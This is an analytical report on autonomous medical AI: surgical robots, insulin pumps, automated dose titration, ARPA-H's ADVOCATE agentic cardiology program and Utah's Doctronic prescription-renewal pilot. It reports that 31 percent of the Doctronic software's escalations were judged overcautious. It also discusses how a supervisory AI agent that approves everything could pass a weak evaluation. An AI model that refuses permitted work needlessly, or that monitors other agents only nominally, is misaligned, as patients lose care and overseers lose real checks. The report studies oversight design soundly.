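*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed every surgical robot that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. The thoracic review puts 86 percent of cleared robots at level 1 and 6 percent at level 3. The most familiar robot, the da Vinci, copies the movements of a surgeon at a console. No newer count seems to exist, but the situation in 2026 is similar. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review from July, describes surgeons as keeping control of planning, decisions during the operation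 and emergency takeover.

The autonomy levels are less exact than they look. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, although much the same machines are rated differently elsewhere. A hospital deciding how closely to supervise a robot would learn more from a list of the actions the robot takes without human approval than from its level.

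### Pig bowel, gallbladders and live rabbits

The best-known early success was the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, which in 2022 joined two ends of bowel by keyhole surgery in live pigs. A human approved the plan before STAR began stitching. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that in four animals its stitches were more consistent in spacing and depth than those of expert surgeons. STAR placed 66 percent of stitches correctly at the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. It relied on a special camera and on fluorescent markers attached to the bowel.

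*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Johns Hopkins and Stanford that works without the markers. It learned from recordings of people operating a da Vinci robot. Every three seconds, one model processes the camera images and produces an instruction in words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a second model turns the instruction into movement. The researchers tested the system on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, none of which it had encountered in training, and it completed all 17 tasks in the clipping and cutting phase on each one.

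ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that SRT-H corrected itself about six times per gallbladder. In a video on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once before a new instruction redirects it to one.

Despite the "zero help" in that headline, a person loaded each clip and changed the instruments, though nobody took over the controls. The robot also didn't remove a gallbladder from start to finish. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the laboratory first dissected the tissue SRT-H learned from until both the bile duct and the artery were clearly visible, which is a hard and dangerous part of the real operation. They also clamped the duct so that bile wouldn't leak, and excluded about 10 percent of specimens because of abnormal anatomy, such as an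 artery crossing the duct, although surgeons can't exclude patients with such anatomy.

Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in three. High reliability is difficult in long procedures. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 99 percent of the time and the robot couldn't recover from failures, it would complete only 84 percent of operations. The self-corrections are therefore some of the best evidence for SRT-H. But human surgeons injure the bile duct in only about three of every thousand gallbladder operations, so by the 3/q rule a robot would need around 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that it did no worse.

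Progress since then has been quick but uneven. *SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) reported that nobody had yet shown a physical robot suturing fully autonomously, from picking up the needle to tying the knot. *SurgAM* (2026) reports that, after surgeons had exposed the vessels on a model of a prostate, a robot clipped them in 49 of 50 attempts.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing an appendix from rabbits. Two robot arms trained on these recordings then operated on four other live rabbits, cutting tissue with an electric current. They completed three of the operations, but a limit on the arms' joints stopped the fourth. The surgeon had to press a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in, because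 the program meant to recognise the phases failed with the camera used in the live operations. Four rabbits are a very small sample, and several of the researchers work for Rosota, a Korean company.

### Taking over during a bleed

Developers of these robots usually propose that a surgeon watch and step in if something goes wrong. SRT-H accepts spoken and touchscreen commands for this purpose. The surgeon is then a human on the loop, in this report's terms, but has only seconds to understand what is happening and take control.

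Suppose that a robot nicks the artery to the gallbladder, which then loses 5 millilitres of blood a second. The times below are invented.

| | Surgeon operating | Surgeon watching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the blood | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| Work out where it is coming from | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| Stop the robot and take the controls | – | 2 seconds |
| Grip the artery | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
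| Total | 5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Blood lost | 25 ml | 60 ml |

A healthy adult can easily spare 60 millilitres of blood, but the blood hides the artery, and a surgeon who grips in a hurry may crush the bile duct beside it. Unless the robot stops by itself, it may also keep operating for eight seconds after losing a clear view.

Real delays could be longer. In a driving simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from an automated car when nothing was urgent. A surgeon in an emergency would presumably hurry, but would also have more to work out than a driver on a clear road.

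A robot that corrects its own mistakes is harder for a surgeon to supervise. When SRT-H's clip applier reached for both tubes, anyone watching had to guess whether the robot was about to fix the mistake or make it permanent. The next instruction could be up to three seconds away, and the surgeon might have no longer than that to step in. A surgeon who had seen the robot recover fifty times would probably wait for it to correct itself.

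Pressing "stop" does not always make the patient safe. A robot holding a torn artery closed should freeze with its grip intact, but one pulling on the bowel may need to let go. The designers have to work out a safe way to stop at each step before anyone operates.

Speed limits can be worked out beforehand too. The distance a tool travels before someone stops it is

**distance = speed × delay**

Yee and colleagues capped their robot at 50 millimetres a second, less than half the surgeon's top speed in the demonstrations. If a watching surgeon takes 1.5 seconds to spot a wrong movement and stop it, a tool moving at the cap travels 75 millimetres in that time. Stopping it within 3 millimetres would require a cap of 2 millimetres a second. Few operations could go that slowly throughout, but a robot could slow down near an artery.

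Other limits don't depend on human reactions. The robot in the rabbit experiment could switch on its cutting current only if its software exceeded an activation threshold and requested the current twice in a row, the instrument's jaws were closed, and the system was armed. These conditions kept a single bad camera frame from starting a burn. An operator could also block the current.

Limits like these should catch sudden or out-of-range movements better than a person can, but they do little to stop a robot from cutting the wrong tube at a permitted speed. A no-go zone around the bile duct only helps if the software has located the duct, which moves when the gripper pulls on it.

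A surgeon is more useful just before the cut. Of SRT-H's 17 tasks, six place clips and only two are cuts. The robot already pauses for someone to change instruments, so a surgeon could use that time to confirm which tube is which. If each check took ten seconds, checking before both cuts would add 20 seconds to the operation and give a human time to think before the irreversible steps.

### Lasers and radiation beams

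Medicine has for some time let machines carry out irreversible acts, which many people would say must stay in human hands. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue underneath. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, also point to robots that mill bone for joint replacements and machines that deliver a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. They put laser eye surgery at level 4, though by the definitions in the table it looks more like level 3, since a human approves the plan. *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* adds Aquablation, a robotic prostate treatment that runs by itself after a human has planned it on images.

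The laser's task is mostly arithmetic once the surgeon has made a plan. A standard approximation for correcting short sight is

**depth in micrometres = (width of treated zone in mm)² × correction in dioptres ÷ 3**

To correct 3 dioptres over a zone 6 millimetres wide, the laser removes 6² × 3 ÷ 3 = 36 micrometres of cornea, which is thinner than most human hairs and too fine for any surgeon to remove by hand. If someone enters 6 dioptres by mistake, the laser will remove 72 micrometres with the same precision, and the tissue can't be put back. Checking the prescription before the laser starts therefore protects the patient far more than watching the laser operate.

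Radiotherapy has the same division of labour. An oncologist prescribes the dose and outlines the tumour, physicists check the plan, and a machine delivers the beam while staff watch from another room. Staff supervision did not prevent a machine called the Therac-25 from massively overdosing six people in the United States and Canada between 1985 and 1987, at least three of whom died. The manufacturer had relied on software for safety checks that earlier models also carried out with hardware.

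Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, describe one in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. A software fault had set up the beam wrongly, but the operator's screen showed only "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She was used to minor faults, so she pressed the key to proceed and gave him a second overdose. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she had no way of knowing that she should use her authority to stop the treatment. A separate device that measured the beam and shut it off could have protected him without her intervention.

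The present arrangements are acceptable because a qualified person approves a complete plan for a particular patient, and the plan specifies nearly everything the machine will do. The target also stays still or moves in ways the machine can track. If an eye drifts too far, the laser pauses, and the surgeon can usually resume without harm. Hospitals can measure outcomes from years of use, and the machines mostly follow fixed programs, so their autonomy is, as Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge, "programmed rather than learned".

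Gallbladder surgery meets few of these conditions today. Nobody can specify every movement beforehand, because the tissue changes shape as soon as an instrument touches it. A pause may leave an artery bleeding. A trained model generates SRT-H's movements, and nobody can predict them all from a plan. Bone surgery is more like corneal surgery, because bone is rigid and a surgeon can set the robot's path from a scan. This helps explain why milling robots arrived so much earlier. Whether a machine should perform an irreversible act on its own should therefore depend on how fully a human can approve the act in advance and whether the machine will stop safely if the patient no longer matches the plan.

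Developers also hope that robots will relieve a shortage of surgeons. Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will lack about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. A robot that needs a surgeon watching throughout saves almost none of that surgeon's time. Having one surgeon watch four robots at once saves time, but the surgeon is slower to take over from any of them. One surgeon could perhaps cover several theatres by video, confirming the anatomy before each cut, but somebody who can stop a bleed would still have to be in each room.

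## Chronic disease: automated monitoring and dose adjustment

Much of the care for chronic illnesses such as high blood pressure, diabetes and heart failure consists of small corrections, which makes it a natural place to let software act without a clinician approving each decision. If a program sets the dose of a blood-pressure tablet slightly too low, the next readings will show it and the program can raise the dose, whereas a surgical robot that cuts the wrong duct cannot undo the cut.

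### A loop of measuring and adjusting

Somebody measures the patient's blood pressure, compares it with a target, adjusts the dose if the two differ, waits for the drug to take effect, and measures again. Doctors call this stepwise adjustment titration. The wait matters because many blood-pressure drugs take weeks to reach their full effect. A program that reacted to every morning's reading would keep raising the dose before the last increase had fully worked.

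Software suits this work because the feedback is frequent and numerical, each step is small, and guidelines already set out many of the rules. It can also adjust doses more often than clinicians tend to. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) notes that clinicians typically adjust insulin at visits three to six months apart. On that schedule, a patient who needs five increases and gets the first today would get the last in one to two years, compared with four weeks if the dose were adjusted weekly.

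Automated dose adjustment works only while three assumptions hold. First, the patient has to respond to the drug much as she did before, and a new illness, failing kidneys or another drug can change her response. Second, the target has to be right for her. Pregnancy can change the target, and it also makes some common blood-pressure drugs dangerous to the baby. Third, any harm has to show up in the number the program measures. A program that measures only blood pressure would record a success when a drug brought a patient's pressure to the target, even if the drug had also been raising the potassium in her blood for weeks.

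### How an insulin pump doses without approval

Closed-loop insulin pumps already give a dangerous drug without anyone approving each dose. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. Too much insulin can leave them unconscious, and a day or two without it can kill them. In Control-IQ, a widely used system, a sensor measures glucose just under the skin every five minutes and sends the readings to an algorithm in the pump. The algorithm predicts the patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the insulin dose to match, as *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* and *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* describe.

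| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
| --- | --- |
| Below 70 | Stops the background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Gives the rate the clinician set |
| Above 160 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

The pump gives only 60 percent of the correction dose its formula calculates. Suppose that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the pump predicts a glucose of 210 and aims for 110. A full correction would be (210 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2 units, so the pump gives at most 1.2, and less if earlier insulin is still working. If the prediction is wrong and her glucose would have leveled off at 150, the full correction would lower it to 50, which is dangerously low, while 1.2 units would lower it to 90. If she does need the rest, the pump can give more an hour later.

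An alarm warns the patient when stopping the insulin won't be enough to prevent low glucose, so she can eat some sugar. If the sensor sends nothing for 20 minutes, the pump returns to the background rate in its settings rather than shutting off, because a patient with type 1 diabetes can't safely go without insulin for long.

*The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* warns that the pump can't take back insulin it has already delivered and doesn't detect when a patient has eaten sugar to treat low glucose. It may then respond to the rise in glucose with more insulin. Patients can switch on a sleep mode that disables the automatic corrections, but they have to remember to do so.

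Nobody could approve these doses one at a time. A reading every five minutes makes 288 a day, so a clinic with 500 pump users would face 144,000 decisions daily. The clinician chooses the settings and reviews the records afterwards. The patient enters meals, changes the tubing every few days and responds to alarms. Much of the oversight has therefore passed to the patient, who sleeps for a third of the day but has more reason than anyone to do it well.

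### What the pump trials found

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 168 people aged 14 or over to use either Control-IQ or a pump and sensor that were not automatically linked. Both groups had the same kind of equipment, so the comparison comes close to isolating the algorithm's effect. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in the target range (70 to 180 mg/dL) rose from 61 to 71 percent with Control-IQ, a gain of about two hours and 24 minutes a day, and stayed at 59 percent in the other group. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that time below 70 mg/dL fell by 29 minutes a day with Control-IQ and by 9 minutes in the other group.

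Neither group had a case of severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose so low that the patient needs someone else's help. But only about 112 people used Control-IQ for half a year each, or 56 patient-years in total, so by the 3/q rule the true rate could still be as high as one episode per 19 patient-years. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin, after the tubing failed, a problem no algorithm can correct by adjusting the dose.

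Later studies support the benefit. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a 2025 meta-analysis of seven trials, found a gain in time in range of 11.75 percentage points. *One Year Real-World Use*, which used records from more than 9,000 users, found a similar gain that lasted all year, with about 1 percent of readings below 70 mg/dL. These records have no control group and cover only people who kept their sensors on.

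Type 2 diabetes is much more common than type 1, and many people with it eventually need insulin too. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), researchers assigned 319 adults on insulin to either a newer version of the system or their usual treatment. Both groups used glucose sensors. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that after 13 weeks HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, had fallen from 8.2 to 7.3 percent with the system and from 8.1 to 7.8 percent with usual treatment. One person using the system had severe hypoglycaemia. The FDA cleared the system for adults with type 2 diabetes in February 2025, according to Healio's *Automated insulin delivery provides range of glycemic benefits in type 2 diabetes* (2025).

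According to 2 Minute Medicine, the trial excluded pregnant women and people taking corticosteroids, which raise glucose, or sulfonylureas, which lower it, among others. The loop's assumptions are likely to fail for these patients, so a good average result is weak evidence that it would work for them.

*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 participants and found a larger gain in time in range, of 22 percentage points. Half of the trials took place in hospitals, and most were small. Adverse events of all kinds were 61 percent more common with automated delivery. The paper concludes that the systems don't increase serious adverse events, but its estimate for those was also 61 percent higher, with a confidence interval running from 17 percent fewer to more than three times as many. The trials had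 too few serious events to show whether the systems increase them.

### Titration by voice, by plan and by language model

Most chronic-disease drugs don't need a decision every five minutes, so a clinician could approve each change. A trial by Nayak and colleagues tested changing insulin doses without that approval. It enrolled 32 adults with type 2 diabetes at four Stanford clinics. For each patient in the automated group, a clinician chose a starting dose, a target glucose range and instructions for changing the dose. The patient then spent about two minutes a day telling an Amazon smart speaker their glucose reading and how much insulin they had taken, and the speaker told them how much to take next. Patients in this group reached the right dose in a median of 15 days.

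| Over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Patients who reached the glucose target | 81% | 25% |
| Average adherence to insulin | 83% | 50% |
| Episodes of mild low glucose | 11 | 10 |
| Average clinic visits | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Clinicians adjusted the protocol for only 4 of the 16 patients with the assistant. The software followed fixed rules from published guidelines and used AI mainly for the conversation. Most of the benefit probably came from checking glucose and adjusting doses more often. Daily conversations may also have reminded people to take their insulin. Average glucose rose in the usual-care group, so the difference between the groups might be smaller in a clinic with an active nurse. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, but following 16 people for eight weeks provides only two and a half patient-years of data.

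A more sophisticated algorithm doesn't necessarily give better results. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a crossover trial by Unsworth and colleagues that compared an ordinary insulin dose calculator with one that learned from each patient's earlier meals. Glucose control was no better with the learning calculator, and patients accepted 78.7 percent of its suggested doses, compared with 93.5 percent of those from the ordinary one.

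Adjusting doses to a plan agreed in advance also works for blood pressure, with or without software. In the TASMINH2 trial (McManus et al., The Lancet, 2010), 527 English patients either had usual care or measured their blood pressure at home and raised their own doses on a schedule agreed with their GP, without needing approval for each change. After a year, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) had fallen by 17.6 mmHg in the self-managing group and 12.2 mmHg in the usual-care group. A later programme run from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston enrolled more than 10,000 people. Pharmacists and unlicensed staff called navigators followed algorithms for blood pressure and cholesterol, and both fell substantially. The programme did not randomise patients, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

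There is less evidence for language models that manage chronic illness. In 2025 Anil Palepu and colleagues tested a version of Google's AMIE designed for care over several visits. AMIE and 21 primary care doctors handled 100 scenarios with actors as patients, and specialists rated AMIE's plans at least as highly as the doctors'. Nobody took the drugs, so the study can't show what would have happened if a patient had side effects such as faintness. There seems to be no published randomised trial in which a language model adjusted real patients' long-term drugs for months.

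### ADVOCATE and the plan to drop approval

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, wants to get there by the end of the decade. Its call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), describes an agent that a doctor would prescribe to patients with heart failure or a previous heart attack. The agent would talk to patients at any hour, read their records and data from wearable devices, suggest diagnoses, and book appointments. It would also change existing prescriptions on its own for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Treating atrial fibrillation often involves anticoagulants, and in the earlier example with invented figures, the benefits of requiring approval for these drugs clearly outweighed the drawbacks.

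A separate supervisory agent would check each output for risk, urgency, accuracy and uncertainty, including the risk of doing nothing. It would let the action proceed, send it to a clinician, or stop the first agent and put it in a safe mode. The call's stated aim is to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve outputs before anyone acts. But it also says the hospitals taking part are expected to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations, so how often clinicians must approve outputs will depend largely on how those hospitals define high risk.

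ARPA-H's call requires a serious error rate under 5 percent after the first year and under 3 percent after the second. If that means 3 percent of actions, and the agent takes 20 actions per patient a year, each patient would experience an average of 0.6 serious errors a year without supervision. A supervisory agent that caught 95 percent of them would cut the average to 0.03, or about one error a year for every 33 patients. If it caught only half because it tended to make the same mistakes as the first agent, the average would be 0.3. ARPA-H therefore wants the two agents to have different models and training.

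The test for the supervisor may also be too easy. By the end of the second year, more than 95 percent of the heart agent's actions must be appropriate, and the supervisor must judge accuracy correctly more than 95 percent of the time. If 96 percent of actions are appropriate and evaluators simply count correct judgments, a supervisor that approved everything would score 96 percent and pass without catching any errors. Planting errors in the test would reveal this failure. According to Apadula in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*, an amendment revised the technical expectations and evaluation criteria, so the targets may have changed since January.

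In September 2026 ARPA-H announced awards to six teams. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will build competing patient agents, Stanford University will build the supervisor, and Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test them. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. The three companies have 24 months to apply for FDA authorisation. The original timetable puts randomised comparisons with usual care in the last 15 months, so results are unlikely before late 2029. Manesh Patel, Duke's chief of cardiology, said AI in medicine has "great promise but little proof" (Duke University School of Medicine, *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*).

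Two of the companies plan to keep the language model from making the final decision. Updoc will check every proposed action against rules that clinicians wrote. Atman Health (2026) says in a press release that its language model will handle conversations and interpret records, while a fixed engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria makes the decisions. The engine should give the same answer every time it gets the same facts, and a cardiologist should be able to see why. But the language model still supplies some of those facts. If a patient says she has been "a bit off her food" and the model doesn't record possible dehydration, the engine will apply its rules correctly to incomplete information.

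### A dose increase during dehydration

The woman with the breast lump takes 10 mg a day of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. A program averages her home readings every two weeks and raises the dose if the average systolic pressure is above 135. On the first 12 mornings she measures 152. Then she has chemotherapy, spends two days vomiting, and measures 118 on both mornings. The average is

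**(12 × 152 + 2 × 118) ÷ 14 = 147**

and the program doubles her dose.

This would usually be a low-stakes decision, but here it could put her in hospital. When a patient is dehydrated, the kidneys keep filtering blood by tightening the small vessels that lead out of their filters. Lisinopril relaxes those vessels, so her kidneys may start to fail, and her potassium can rise enough to disturb her heartbeat. She might only feel tired, which she would expect after chemotherapy. If nobody repeats her blood test, her next dose of carboplatin could also be too high, because it is calculated from her kidney function.

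Requiring a doctor's approval wouldn't necessarily prevent a dangerous dose increase. A doctor with 40 such requests to review, who saw "average 147, target 135", would probably approve the increase. The program or the doctor first needs the information that makes it dangerous, and each missing fact suggests a rule.

| What made the increase unsafe | What the program should check | What it should do |
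| --- | --- | --- |
| She was vomiting | Ask at each check-in about vomiting, diarrhoea, fever and drinking less | Hold the increase and have a clinician call that day |
| Her pressure had already dropped | Compare the last two readings with the average | Do the same if they are 20 mmHg lower, or below 100 |
| Nobody knew how her kidneys were working | Find the date and results of her last blood test | Hold until she has a recent test; escalate if potassium is above 5.0 mmol/L or creatinine is up by 30 percent |
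| She had started new drugs | Check her prescriptions and ask about painkillers bought without one | Hold until a pharmacist or doctor has reviewed the combination |

The blood-test limits follow NICE's guidance on this type of drug for people with kidney disease. The others are examples that a clinic would need to adjust. Any one of the four would have stopped this increase, which is useful because patients forget to mention things. The program should also withhold the increase if she doesn't answer the questions, since she may be too ill to pick up her phone.

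Keeping the dose unchanged isn't enough for the first two rules, because even her usual 10 mg of lisinopril may be unsafe while she is dehydrated. Doctors often advise patients to pause it until they are eating and drinking normally. A clinician should make that decision, since a pause that is harmless for most people with high blood pressure could be risky for someone with heart failure.

Escalation makes more sense here than reviewing everyone, according to the rule for when approval is worthwhile. Suppose that a dose increase seriously harms one well patient in 5,000 and one dehydrated patient in 50, and that all other figures match those for anticoagulants in the earlier table. Reviewing the increase for a well patient prevents 0.0002 × 0.5 × 500 × 0.7 = 0.035 units of harm, slightly less than the review's burden of 0.04, while reviewing it for a dehydrated patient prevents 3.5 units.

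Escalation rules also raise false alarms. In Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals, doctors considered 31 percent of the program's escalations overly cautious, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That rate would be tolerable for blood pressure treatment, because an unnecessary call takes a nurse a few minutes and delays a small dose increase by a week. If 1,000 patients check in weekly and 2 percent report vomiting or a similar problem, the nurse has 20 calls to make each week.

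### What doctors notice at refill visits

Many doctors would object that a refill visit is also a chance to notice other problems. A patient who comes in for blood-pressure tablets may have a changed mole, a new tremor, or a bruise that she doesn't want to explain. The program is limited to prewritten questions, and she may not think any of these signs worth reporting.

This is a real loss if automation replaces the visits. If one visit in 200 turned up something serious, a clinic that cancelled 3,000 visits a year would miss or delay about 15 such findings. But a clinic can automate dosing and keep the visits. In the trial by Nayak and colleagues, both groups saw a clinician equally often, and patients with the voice assistant presumably had less to discuss about insulin at those visits.

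Looking for unexpected problems may also achieve less than doctors hope. A Cochrane review published in 2019 found that general health checks had little or no effect on deaths, in trials with more than 250,000 participants. Those trials enrolled people from the general population, who differ from older patients with several illnesses, and death rates don't measure the benefit of noticing a patient's depression. Still, the review makes it hard to justify frequent refill visits mainly as a way to find unexpected problems.

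Some patients already go without these visits. Hashem Zikry's article in the Los Angeles Times describes a man with diabetes who hadn't seen his specialist for months because appointments were scarce. During that time, he had no specialist visits at which a doctor might have noticed another problem, such as a suspicious mole.

A clinic can let the program adjust and renew the tablets, and separately book every patient for a longer visit once a year, or more often for those who are frail, with time to examine them and ask open questions. Some people come in only because they need the prescription, so the clinic would have to contact those who miss the visit, but it shouldn't cut off their tablets as a penalty. If a blood test that the drug requires is overdue, however, a clinician should decide whether it is safer to continue the tablets or stop them.

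## Utah's trials of AI that renews and writes prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the programme the first in the country in which a state lets AI legally take part in renewal decisions. Doctors began by approving every renewal, and the plan is to phase out this step. The trial therefore tests how much evidence a regulator needs before clinicians can stop checking each case.

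Software that authorised prescriptions in Utah would normally break the state's licensing rules. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company. The Utah Code defines this as an agreement that lets the company use AI despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. The agency that enforces the law or rule must also sign.

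The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out Doctronic's terms. The state's licensing division promises that for 12 months it won't act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the company's software renews a prescription. It makes a similar promise to doctors whose names appear on renewals for patients they have never dealt with. The agreement doesn't change federal law or patients' right to sue, and the office can end it at any time.

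### One renewal, from identity check to pharmacy

Suppose the woman with the breast lump lives in Utah and has no refills left on her lisinopril. She goes to Doctronic's website, which must first disclose that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use her data, and how she can complain to the state. She creates an account, proves her identity through an outside service, and photographs the label on her old bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name on the label matches hers. It then checks Surescripts, a network with records of prescriptions filled by pharmacies, to see whether a doctor has since changed the dose. If so, the case goes to a clinician.

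Next, the software asks what she takes the tablets for and whether they are working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and any blood tests that her treatment requires. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It isn't allowed to start a drug or change a dose, and she can ask for a human at any point.

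In the first phase, a doctor reviews each recommended renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it back to one of Doctronic's doctors. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the fee was $4 per renewal at launch. Patients whose requests the software doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a doctor, according to Medical Economics (2026).

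The safety of her renewal depends heavily on her answers. Surescripts has no kidney tests and probably wouldn't show her chemotherapy, because hospital infusions aren't pharmacy fills. If she mentions that she has been vomiting, the software should escalate. But if she thinks her cancer is unrelated to her blood pressure and answers that nothing has changed, the software may renew the lisinopril. A doctor who sees only what the software collected may also approve the renewal.

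### What is on the formulary

The formulary attached to the agreement has 192 entries, including statins, inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood-pressure tablets. The state has since removed two, butalbital (a sedative in some headache tablets) and flecainide (a drug for irregular heartbeat). The programme excludes controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because people may misuse them), injectable drugs, including insulin, and short courses of antibiotics.

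Some drugs on this list, such as vitamin E and melatonin, carry much less risk than others, such as the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues named anticoagulants among the drugs that AI shouldn't start, stop or substantially change by itself. A renewal does none of these, but renewing an anticoagulant can still seriously harm a patient who has developed a bleeding ulcer since the last prescription.

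Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Its software proposed the same treatment plan as the clinician in 99.2 percent of them and the same leading diagnosis in 81 percent. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care also differs from renewing a prescription, where the diagnosis and treatment already exist and the danger usually comes from something that has changed since.

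### How the state plans to withdraw approval

The agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10 percent sample, but under the signed agreement doctors must review every renewal in that phase.

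Accounts also differ on whether the first 250 reviews are required in total or for each drug class. The agreement requires 250 patients altogether, but Becker's and Medical Economics both reported in January that doctors would review 250 in each class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the threshold was originally 250 in total, and the state later changed it to 250 prescriptions in each medication group. Moving to the second phase also requires the office's approval.

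The change is an improvement, because the first 250 renewals could have been mostly statins and blood-pressure tablets. But the groups may still be too broad. The formulary sorts drugs into nine classes, and flecainide was in the cardiovascular class with atorvastatin, a common statin. If the state uses those classes as its groups, a drug like flecainide could reach the second phase before a doctor had reviewed any renewals of it.

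According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch. The pilot's 12-month term ran to October 2026. The state may extend it, but there seems to be no public announcement of an extension or of any drug group reaching the second phase.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum score. In a separate pilot, Legion Health's software renews psychiatric prescriptions and must reach more than 98 percent agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. It must also escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

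### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The first doctor to review the renewal recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors supported 97 percent of the renewal recommendations. Doctors thought 69 percent of the escalations were right and 31 percent were overcautious.

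Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The table shows the percentages as results per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Doctors' judgment | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second would renew | 43 |
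| Renew | Neither doctor would renew yet | 22 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The software and the first doctor agreed on 848 of the 1,000 requests. When they disagreed, the software was more often the cautious one.

The 97 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because a second doctor saw a recommendation only if the first had questioned it, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctors accepted, and had questioned 9 percent of them, they would have questioned another 59. At least one doctor would then have wanted more information in 124 of the 720 recommended renewals, or 17 percent. A fairer method would send a random sample of all the recommendations to a second doctor who didn't know what the software or the first doctor had decided.

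The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the company has an interest in leaving the first phase. They did question 9 percent of the recommendations, but they judged each case from information the software had gathered, and their agreement is weak evidence that they would have caught a dangerous renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review.

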